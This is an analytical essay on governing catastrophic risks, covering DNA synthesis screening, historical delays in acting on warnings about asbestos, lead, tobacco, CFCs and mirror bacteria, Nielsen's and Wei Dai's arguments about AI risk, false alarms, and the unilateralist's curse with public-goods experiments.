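Industry's oldest complaint about screening is its cost. As *Safety by design* explained in 2023, DNA keeps getting cheaper to make but screening doesn't, so a company that screens is at a growing disadvantage against one that doesn't. A law that binds every competitor removes most of that disadvantage, so the objection applies to voluntary screening at least as much as to compulsory screening.

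That probably explains why much of the industry now wants a law. In June 2026, executives of American DNA manufacturers, Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening and record-keeping, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI, the Foundation for American Innovation, is a think tank that helped organise the letter. In the text printed by GEN (*open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*), the signatories argue that records would let investigators trace a threat to its source even if screening had missed it. Records don't require anyone to judge intent in advance, so they avoid the base-rate problem, but apart from deterrence they help only after something has gone wrong.

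When large companies ask for regulation, it is reasonable to suspect that they want to burden smaller rivals. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists this kind of regulatory capture among the policy's challenges. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) replies that uniform standards make capture harder and that free screening tools are available. This is only partly convincing, because software is the cheap part of screening, and a small company still needs someone who can interpret a flag and question a customer. It could, however, pay an outside firm for each review, and its costs would then grow with its sales.

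Suppliers also worry about confidentiality. A customer's sequence may be a valuable trade secret, and *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that suppliers usually promise in their contracts not to share it with third parties. That makes them reluctant to send orders to an outside screener. SecureDNA addresses this with cryptography. The supplier scrambles the sequence before sending it, and the database compares it with a list scrambled in the same way. Under normal operation, the comparison reveals any matches but not the rest of the order. If this works as designed, confidentiality is a much weaker reason to avoid outside screening.

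Researchers fear delays and paperwork. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who helped develop SecureDNA, welcomes the new American policy but expects it to create an enormous amount of work for universities' biosafety officers. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much in a short time. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports both comments from an article in *Science*. NTI also points out that NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding.

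RAND Europe tried to weigh such costs against the benefits for the EU, counting compliance costs and research that screening would delay, change, prevent or drive abroad. It estimated annual net benefits of €193 million for voluntary guidance, about €1.1 billion for rules tied to EU research funding, and about €4.6 billion for compulsory screening. It also estimated that compulsory screening would bring €6 in benefits for every €1 spent, which implies costs of roughly €0.9 billion a year.

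Those totals are much less certain than they look, because nobody knows how often an accident or attack involving synthetic DNA would occur without screening. If the true benefit were a sixth of the estimate, compulsory screening would only break even. Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for DNA security, also helped pay for the study. The ranking of the three options is more believable than the totals, since compulsory rules would cover the parts of the market that the other two options leave out.

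王 also reports an objection by Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that the American policy may concentrate too much on one route. Synthetic DNA isn't the only way to obtain or alter a pathogen, and the rules for desktop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in laboratories. Gronvall still considers screening necessary, but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks and don't depend on guessing anyone's intentions.

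## Why warnings are slow to persuade

Tests and screening prevent harm only when somebody with the power to act believes the results. For asbestos, that took most of a century. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a European Environment Agency report, dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, when British factory inspectors described the injuries that asbestos dust was causing. Britain began to regulate the dust in 1931 and banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. Governments acted much faster on some other hazards.

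| Hazard | Early warning | Major restriction | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asbestos | 1898, British factory inspectors | 1999, Britain bans the last type | 101 |
| Leaded petrol | 1925, scientists at a US government conference | 1996, the US bans it for road vehicles | 71 |
| Tobacco | 1950, large studies link smoking to lung cancer | 2003, countries adopt a global treaty | 53 |
| CFCs | 1974, Rowland and Molina | 1987, countries agree the Montreal Protocol | 13 |
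| Mirror bacteria | 2024, 38 scientists | 2026, the US bars federal funding | under 2 |

The gaps depend heavily on which events the table includes. In 1965, only 15 years after the studies of 1950, Congress passed a law requiring health warnings on cigarette packets, which makes the response to tobacco look almost as quick as the response to CFCs. But cigarettes are still on sale, whereas the treaty on CFCs has ended nearly all production. The starting dates are also uncertain, since scientists may have missed clues about CFCs before 1974.

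### How companies kept the question open

The American engineer Thomas Midgley found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Three years later, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that was making it. At a government conference in 1925, scientists warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. An official committee found no good grounds for a ban but called for more research, and for about forty years the lead industry paid for most of it. Robert Kehoe, the scientist who ran much of this work, held that companies should carry on until someone proved harm and then stop, but hardly anyone outside the industry had the money to look for proof.

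In January 1954, American cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for research into whether smoking was harmful. But in a 1969 internal memo, the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

A company can delay action by keeping the question of its product's safety open, without having to show that the product is safe. This is easy when a disease takes decades to appear and has several possible causes. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) cites leaked documents showing that some companies recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians in advance, to call on if anyone linked their products to a hazard.

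Some of the delay involves no dishonesty. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames vested interests, but also scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. It also notes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the harm from doing nothing comes later and falls on people who are harder to identify. In 1935, for example, an asbestos manufacturer could work out what a ban would cost, but nobody could name the people who would fall ill in 1970.

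### The ozone treaty

Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs. The industry disputed Rowland and Molina's warning, much as the lead industry had disputed earlier warnings about lead. But DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 newspaper advertisements that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, where manufacturers had cheap substitutes.

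In May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer above their station was losing about a third of its thickness each spring, much more than anyone had predicted. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would phase the chemicals out.

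Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they had proof that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone loss. About two weeks after the signing, scientists announced the aircraft measurements that largely settled the question. The treaty required regular reviews of the science, so governments could begin with a 50 percent cut and tighten it later. They did so in 1990 and again in 1992, when they agreed to end production in industrial countries by 1996.

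### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural life uses almost only left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and evolution can't produce one from existing life, but scientists might eventually be able to make one in a laboratory.

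In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape notice and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. Most antibiotics would not work against them, according to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Doctors might develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but probably could not protect every other species at risk.

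Biologists had discussed mirror life informally for decades without seeing this danger clearly. *Biological risk from the mirror world* reports that in 2010 the geneticist George Church told the magazine *Wired* that mirror pathogens couldn't infect people. Church later signed the warning. Most of the other scientists involved were also sceptical at first. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of them had worked towards mirror life, and they believe that nobody is now trying to create mirror bacteria. Nautilus' *What to Know About Mirror Life* describes teams that considered the work but gave it up once they understood the risks.

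Institutions have followed, mostly with recommendations and funding decisions. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, and that two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for such work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments as steps towards regulation. According to the United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers want responsible policies in place well before mirror life becomes feasible.

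The United States went furthest. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in one sentence of a footnote. According to another footnote, only a new statute could stop such research at every American institution, including those that use private money. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to publish their detailed rules. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (September 2026) reported that no government had yet banned the research by law and that scientists disagreed about whether governments should do so now.

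Much of the disagreement is about where research should stop. Mirror molecules that can't reproduce may make longer-lasting drugs, and few people want to ban them. Some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery cells use to make proteins, because it would be a major step towards a living mirror cell. At a meeting described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to that Geneva foundation, preferred clear, narrow red lines to sweeping global rules and noted that public narratives can get ahead of the science. The WHO estimates that mirror life is at least a decade away, which leaves time for debate. But BBC Science Focus reports that the UN's advisers concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make it was growing.

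### What the fast cases had in common

The warnings about CFCs and mirror bacteria came from respected scientists who could explain exactly how the harm would happen. Governments could begin with a partial measure, such as banning spray cans or withholding research money. It also helped that the people who had to stop had alternatives. DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, and researchers who want mirror molecules can make them chemically without growing mirror bacteria.

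Stronger evidence doesn't always make a warning persuade people faster. In 1930 the British factory doctor Edward Merewether reported scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers he had examined, but Britain didn't ban asbestos completely until 1999. No one has ever fallen ill from a mirror bacterium, yet within two years the warning about mirror life had persuaded most of the people who might have built one. The asbestos companies had factories and customers to protect, while the biologists had at most a research plan. Five famous cases can't prove that having less to lose made the difference, but it fits them better than the quality of the science does.

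### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

Some warnings are hard to make convincing even when nobody has a business to protect. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that affect arguments about whether AI far more capable than people could destroy humanity.

The most direct way to show that a catastrophe is possible is to describe how to cause it, but a good enough description would help someone do it. Nielsen gives the example of instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb. He once heard an AI investor complain that people who worry about AI never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. Nielsen sympathises, but thinks the vagueness is worth keeping.

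The danger of publishing details is a serious obstacle to warning people only when a lack of knowledge is what prevents misuse. Nobody could misuse the discovery that CFCs destroy ozone. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria published a detailed technical report on the danger, and its readers still can't build the bacteria. Scientists can also give governments sensitive details in private, as Szilard and Einstein did with Roosevelt. Nielsen notes that they made specific claims about which materials would undergo fission and why. But a warning without details is hard to judge, because someone with no evidence can also claim to have evidence that is too dangerous to publish. That claim should therefore not change an outsider's mind very much.

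Nielsen also argues that a sufficiently strong argument for a danger will probably lead people to avert it. If someone around 1940 had shown convincingly that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. The ozone treaty fits this pattern, but asbestos and tobacco fit it badly, because governments took decades to act on evidence that had already convinced most specialists. Counting evidence as "sufficiently strong" only once people act on it would make the claim true by definition. Averting a danger makes it harder to show afterwards that the warning was right, but it doesn't make the danger harder to argue for beforehand.

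The remaining paradox applies only to superhuman AI. If people can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence, so nobody can give a detailed example of a plan that only such an AI could think of. But people can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps. A beginner can be confident of losing to a chess champion without foreseeing a single move. That confidence comes from the records of many games, though, and humanity has no record of contests with a superintelligent AI. A route that people can describe is still useful evidence, since a more capable AI could presumably follow it too.

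According to Nielsen, these problems also make it hard to argue well against the danger. Someone who wants to show that AI can't destroy humanity has to rule out methods that nobody has thought of. He contrasts this with time dilation, which sounded absurd but which experiments forced physicists to accept remarkably quickly. He thinks experts often fall back on "vibe and tribe" when judging AI, and that this is often sensible because the evidence on both sides is weak.

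### Problems that leaders can and can't readily understand

The computer engineer Wei Dai calls an AI safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure or commonly overlooked. A chatbot that explains how to make a bomb is a legible problem, while an AI that slowly distorts its users' moral beliefs is probably much less legible.

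Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while it has a serious flaw that they understand. If researchers fix that flaw, the release comes sooner, leaving less time to deal with the flaws that leaders don't understand. Work on problems that leaders already understand could therefore do little good or even make things worse, and explaining to them a problem they don't understand would be almost as valuable as solving it.

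Dai's argument depends on leaders waiting until obvious problems are fixed, and often they don't. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. About a week later the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. If companies would release a flawed system anyway, fixing an obvious flaw is an improvement. Researchers may also need to solve obvious problems to learn how to solve obscure ones. Dai's point about the value of explaining hidden dangers is stronger. Even leading biologists didn't recognize the danger of mirror bacteria until a few of them studied immune evasion closely, and after that the field changed course quickly.

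Even leaders who understand a problem may not know how serious it is. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", similar to Collingridge's, that is especially severe for AI because the systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. For example, they report many documented cases of criminals using AI for fraud and blackmail but little systematic data on how common or serious these crimes are. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Most such measures are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them.

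### False alarms

Refuting an alarm also takes much more work than raising one. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. Other researchers had to run large studies to show that there was no link, including a Danish one in 2002 that followed more than half a million children. Meanwhile, many British parents declined the vaccine. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

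In *But Is It True?* (1995), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky examined the evidence behind many environmental scares with a group of students and concluded that many of the scares were unfounded. If he was right, being slow to believe warnings also has benefits, because a society that acted on every warning would waste a great deal of money.

Hansen and Tickner tested this claim by collecting examples from people who made it. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few works, including Wildavsky's. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk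 did not exist.

Only four of the 88 cases passed. In those cases, the US government vaccinated people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, held back approval of irradiated food and had farmers plant extra maize because of a plant disease. The risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases, and the evidence was still unsettled in another third. The rest included alarms that had never led to regulation and cases in which the proposed remedy carried risks of its own.

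The list contains only cases that somebody had called false alarms, so four out of 88 is not the false-alarm rate for warnings in general. Because critics had picked these cases as examples of needless worry, it is more striking that roughly 29 of them did warrant concern.

This result depends heavily on the definition, though. The definition excludes the vaccine scare, which did real damage, because no government restricted the vaccine. It also makes a false alarm very hard to confirm, since proving that something is harmless takes so much evidence. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". A risk could also be real but much smaller than people had feared. Wildavsky thought that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. Hansen and Tickner count it as a real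 risk because it had damaged some sensitive forests, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir, although the same official assessment found no known harm to most forests. Their review shows that completely baseless regulation is rarer than critics suggested, but not how often governments overreact.

### How many false alarms are worth it?

A precaution that costs C and would prevent a harm of size H is worth taking if the probability of the harm is greater than C/H. The swine flu programme of 1976 illustrates this. After one soldier died and others fell ill at an army base in New Jersey, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country against a virus that resembled the deadly strain of 1918. The government stopped the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because it had found more cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, among vaccinated people.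 By mid-December, it had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

By Hansen and Tickner's figures, the vaccination program cost about $124 million directly and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $100 million, for a total of about $224 million. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion and killed about 33,000 people. If vaccination could have prevented all the losses from a similar pandemic, it was worth $224 million at any probability above about 6% (224 ÷ 3,900). If it could have prevented only half, the threshold would be about 11%. A government that vaccinated at an 11% probability would be justified, even though the pandemic would not occur in almost nine cases out of ten.

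This calculation leaves out the effect on trust. The press treated the programme as a fiasco, and people who remember one false alarm may ignore the next. Governments can reduce this risk by preparing before they commit to acting. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee hardly discussed this, partly because its leading members thought distribution would take too long. Even so, Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew at the time.

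### When prevention works

A successful precaution can look exactly like a response to a false alarm. No disaster follows if the danger is real and the precaution works perfectly, or if the danger was never real. Because the outcome is certain in both cases, by Bayes' rule it is not evidence for either. If the precaution would prevent only 80% of real disasters, a year without a disaster is slight evidence against the danger, because the chance of such a year is at least 80% if the danger is real and 100% if it isn't.

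Even well-informed people can lose track of why a danger stopped worrying them. Nielsen worried about acid rain as a teenager and writes that it later faded as a concern "for reasons I only partly understand". One important reason is that a 1990 US law dramatically cut sulphur emissions from power stations. Other worries of the same period faded without a comparable plan to address them. He mentions the "population bomb", which was largely averted by growing cities, birth control and better food production.

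When a predicted harm doesn't happen, investigators need other evidence to tell whether precautions prevented it or the warning was wrong. They can compare places that took precautions with places that didn't, or check whether the mechanism behind the warning is real. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol and found that about two-thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Scientists can trust this kind of model because they have measured how chlorine destroys ozone. The warning about mirror bacteria will be harder to check, because nobody will find out whether it was right unless someone makes the bacteria, which the scientists want to prevent.

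### Public concern about AI and federal law

Warnings about AI have already reached most Americans. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026). Yet as of December 4, 2026, none of the three major federal proposals to regulate the most advanced AI had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

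This shows that widespread concern doesn't quickly or automatically produce a law, but Congress hasn't necessarily rejected the warnings. One of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. Legislators may also agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about the remedy, or think that other matters are more urgent. The poll combines people who are very concerned with people who are only somewhat concerned, and someone in either group may not want a particular bill or base their vote on the issue. Although there is no federal law, California passed a law on advanced AI in 2025.

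The poll is also poor evidence about the danger itself, since many people worried about the measles vaccine and most smokers in 1950 did not worry about cigarettes. Public opinion matters here because it affects what governments can do.

In some respects AI resembles the hazards on which governments acted slowly. Companies earn money from it, customers rely on it, and the worst feared harms have not happened. But unlike tobacco executives, many people in the AI industry discuss the danger openly. Nielsen found that people at AI companies routinely quoted their "probability of doom", though he thinks the phrase is useful mainly as marketing and encourages fatalism. Insiders also made the warning about mirror life persuasive, but they could give up their project without losing much, whereas an AI company that stopped would lose its business to competitors.

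Even with a quick vote, most measures in the SAFE AI Act would not start until 18 months after it became law. If it had become law on December 4, 2026, they would have begun in June 2028.

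## Why one actor can create what many must agree to prevent

Even when a warning persuades almost everyone, the few people it doesn't persuade may be enough to create the hazard. Suppose n actors (laboratories, firms or states) could each create it, and each goes ahead with probability p, independently of the others. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

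1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 100 actors independently has a 1% chance of creating a hazard, the chance that at least one does is about 63%, which leaves a 37% chance that all of them refrain. Raising that to 90% would require cutting each actor's chance to about 0.1%. If the 1% is a yearly figure, the chance that all 100 refrain for ten years is about 1 in 23,000.

When p is small, the risk depends almost entirely on n × p, the number of actors expected to go ahead. Halving the number of capable actors therefore reduces the risk about as much as halving each one's chance of going ahead. As a technology gets cheaper and more people can use it, each of them must be less likely to go ahead for the risk to stay the same.

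### The unilateralist's curse

Actors who go ahead need not be malicious or greedy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who have accidentally made a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, but it could also help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The most optimistic scientist has decided for the whole group, even though all of them wanted to do good.

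In this model, each agent's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, and the agent goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose a harmful project has a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%. The group is biased toward going ahead even though no single agent is, because the project happens whenever the highest estimate is positive.

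Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to call the publication a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin made a mistake when he brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, partly for the hunting. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

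### Remedies

The agents may not be able to solve this problem by sharing what they know before anyone acts. They may not know who the others are, and sometimes they disagree about whether to share the information at all.

Agents who can't talk to each other can still leave a margin of safety by going ahead only when they estimate that a project's value is well above zero. Experienced bidders do something similar at auctions. The winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize, so they bid less than they think it is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if good and bad projects are equally common, two agents should each go ahead only when their estimate is above 0.54, and four agents only when it is above 1. With four agents, this rule cuts the chance that someone launches the harmful project from 50% to 9%, while a good project with a value of +1 would still go ahead 94% of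 the time.

A majority vote would make the harmful project much less likely to go ahead. Five agents acting separately would launch it 58% of the time, but a majority of them would favour it only 3% of the time. Even letting one agent decide for the group would reduce the figure to 16%, if that agent were chosen by a trait unrelated to optimism, such as height. American microbiologists made a group decision of this kind in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975.

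A simple majority may not be enough to approve an action when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, considers cooling the planet with reflective particles, which is so cheap that one frightened state could do it alone, with effects on every other state. He calls this a "free driver" problem and proposes requiring approval from a supermajority of states.

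*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the curse affects only agents who don't think about what the others know. A scientist's decision to publish makes a difference only if nobody else publishes, and in that case the others presumably think publication is harmful, so the scientist should doubt their own view. But if everyone reasons like this and stays silent, the silence no longer reveals what anyone thinks. The post shows that rational agents therefore act on a favourable opinion only some of the time. With 15 scientists who are each right 75% of the time, each one who favours publication goes ahead about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then appears about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone simply follows their own judgement. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

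So careful reasoning helps, but much less than talking does. The post also cites evidence that firms bid quite rationally in federal auctions. This is only mildly reassuring, because a firm that overbids loses its own money, while most of the harm from publishing hazardous information falls on other people.

### When deferring to the group does harm

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case themselves and concede that following their principle might not have improved history. They suggest that people may be more likely to remember the mavericks who were right than those who were wrong.

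*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, argues that people already conform too much because dissenters risk losing funding, promotion and sometimes their freedom. It lists people who did great good by acting alone, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. It recommends arguing about specific harms instead of appealing to a general rule of deference. Some readers replied that the past is a poor guide because new technologies increasingly have global effects that nobody can reverse. Their objection seems to apply to an engineered pathogen but not to most inventions.

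Existing institutions often deal with the problem. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and expected future AI to involve all three.

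Vetoes produce the same curse in reverse. If five states can each block a good treaty, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, at least one will block it 58% of the time. Requiring unanimity to create something therefore prevents many hazards, but the same requirement blocks many protections when it applies to restrictions. International law mostly requires states to agree to restrictions, since a state that doesn't sign a treaty is generally not bound by it.

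### Best-shot and weakest-link goods

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other possibilities: "best-shot" goods, where only the largest contribution counts, and "weakest-link" goods, where only the smallest does, as with a chain in which each person is responsible for one link.

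Creating a hazard follows the best-shot rule, because one success is enough however many others fail or abstain. Global restraint follows the weakest-link rule, because it fails if any one actor breaks it. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a best-shot group attacking a weakest-link group. In equilibrium, only one attacker makes any effort, while all the defenders must make the same effort. If every player values winning at €100 and the defenders coordinate as well as they can, the active attacker and each defender spend €25. Each side wins half the time, but ten defenders spend €250 in total.

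The roles can also be reversed. Chowdhury and Topolyan give the example of companies that secretly fix prices in several countries. Any one competition authority can expose the whole cartel, so every company has to keep the secret. The same should apply to a large group secretly building a weapon, though not to someone working alone.

Some defences are best-shot too. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of a book by the economist Scott Barrett, gives the example of a system for deflecting asteroids, which one country could build for everyone. Similarly, a single team can design a vaccine that the whole world can use. But eradicating a disease with that vaccine, as in the review's example of polio, is a weakest-link task, because the disease can spread again from any country that fails to eliminate it.

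People have less reason to free ride on weakest-link goods, because nobody else can make up for what they fail to do. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding under this rule and the most under best-shot. This suggests that states may show restraint more willingly than they fund a vaccine that someone else might pay for. But this advantage depends on everyone wanting the shared result. Someone who shirks an ordinary weakest-link task only saves effort, while an actor who breaks a ban may gain a weapon or a market. This may be why Barrett covers "mutual restraint" in a separate chapter from weakest links.

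### Games about a shared catastrophe

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether groups can cooperate to avoid a disaster. The experiment put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student had €11 and could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before deciding, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. The instructions didn't mention climate change.

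If all ten students in a group give 15 chips, each spends €6, gets €7.50 back and avoids a €15 loss. Withholding one expensive chip would save a student 95 cents but cost €15, so nobody gains by cheating as long as the others keep to the plan. Eight of the ten groups reached the target of 150 chips. In each of the other two, a single student gave far less than promised, so 2% of the students caused 20% of the groups to fail.

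In another version, the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, and all ten groups succeeded. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the average group pledged 158 chips and gave only 77. Nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93% chance of it. Results were about as bad when both the threshold and the loss were uncertain.

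No single chip is decisive any more. Between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip cuts the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each student. With the usual 5 cents added, a €1 chip returns 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the group.

A narrower range makes each chip matter more. By this reasoning, an individual gains from buying the expensive chips only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips (15 ÷ 0.95). *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared five ranges, with ten groups for each.

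| Threshold (chips) | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down as the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20, which the theory had predicted. In these games, one student could make up for another's low contribution by giving more. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) found that uncertainty about the threshold is particularly damaging under the weakest-link rule, where no one can make up for a low contribution.

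### From students to states and firms

Governments should find it easier to cooperate than the students did, because they negotiate for years, know who broke the last agreement and can retaliate. The students were anonymous, played for real money only once, and could communicate only through numbers. But they also knew the exact odds and had identical interests, and governments have neither advantage. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that climate negotiators behaved much like the students, agreeing on a target of 2°C and then pledging too little to meet it. That is only one case, and fossil fuels are so valuable that countries might have pledged too little even if they had known the threshold exactly.

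The games also fit some hazards much better than others. The game with the uncertain threshold represents hazards like pollution, which builds up towards a threshold that nobody can locate. With a pathogen that one laboratory could make, everybody knows that one defector is enough, but people dispute whether the danger is real. The students did well when the size of the loss was uncertain, but the loss was never below €10, so cooperating was always worth the cost. The result doesn't show that groups would cooperate against a danger that may not exist.

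### When actors influence each other

The 63% figure assumes that each actor decides independently, which is rarely true. Suppose that nobody goes ahead in normal times, but that there is a 10% chance of a crisis in which each of the 100 actors has a 10% chance of going ahead. Each actor's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 63% to about 10%. The formula therefore overstates this chance when actors respond to the same events, although in this example a crisis would lead about ten of them to go ahead at once.

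Actors can also influence one another in ways that raise the average chance of going ahead. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project, according to Bostrom et al. Any actor can reason similarly. If each of 100 actors has a 1% chance of going ahead, one who holds back knows there is still a 63% chance that another will do so, and restraint may therefore seem to give up the benefits without preventing the harm.

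*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports that communication improved the results of a similar game, even in culturally mixed groups, but that committed free riders ignored it. This is a serious limitation in a weakest-link problem, where the least cooperative person determines the result.

Sanctions can work where persuasion fails. If a state loses more from trade restrictions than it gains by staying outside a treaty, it will want to join once enough others have. Barrett and Dannenberg credit the ozone treaty's success to such restrictions. They also cite the rules on oil pollution from tankers, which set a technical standard that became more worthwhile for each country as others adopted it. Norms can work without penalties in a small field, as they have so far with mirror life, but they have little influence on people who join the field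 later or work outside it.

Shared suppliers reduce the number of decisions needed to prevent misuse. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA for everyone, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesiser. If 100 laboratories depend on five suppliers, prevention requires five companies to refuse a dangerous order rather than 100 laboratories to refrain from placing one. A single supplier's mistake is still enough to let the order through. If each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting it, a customer who tries all five has a 23% chance of success.

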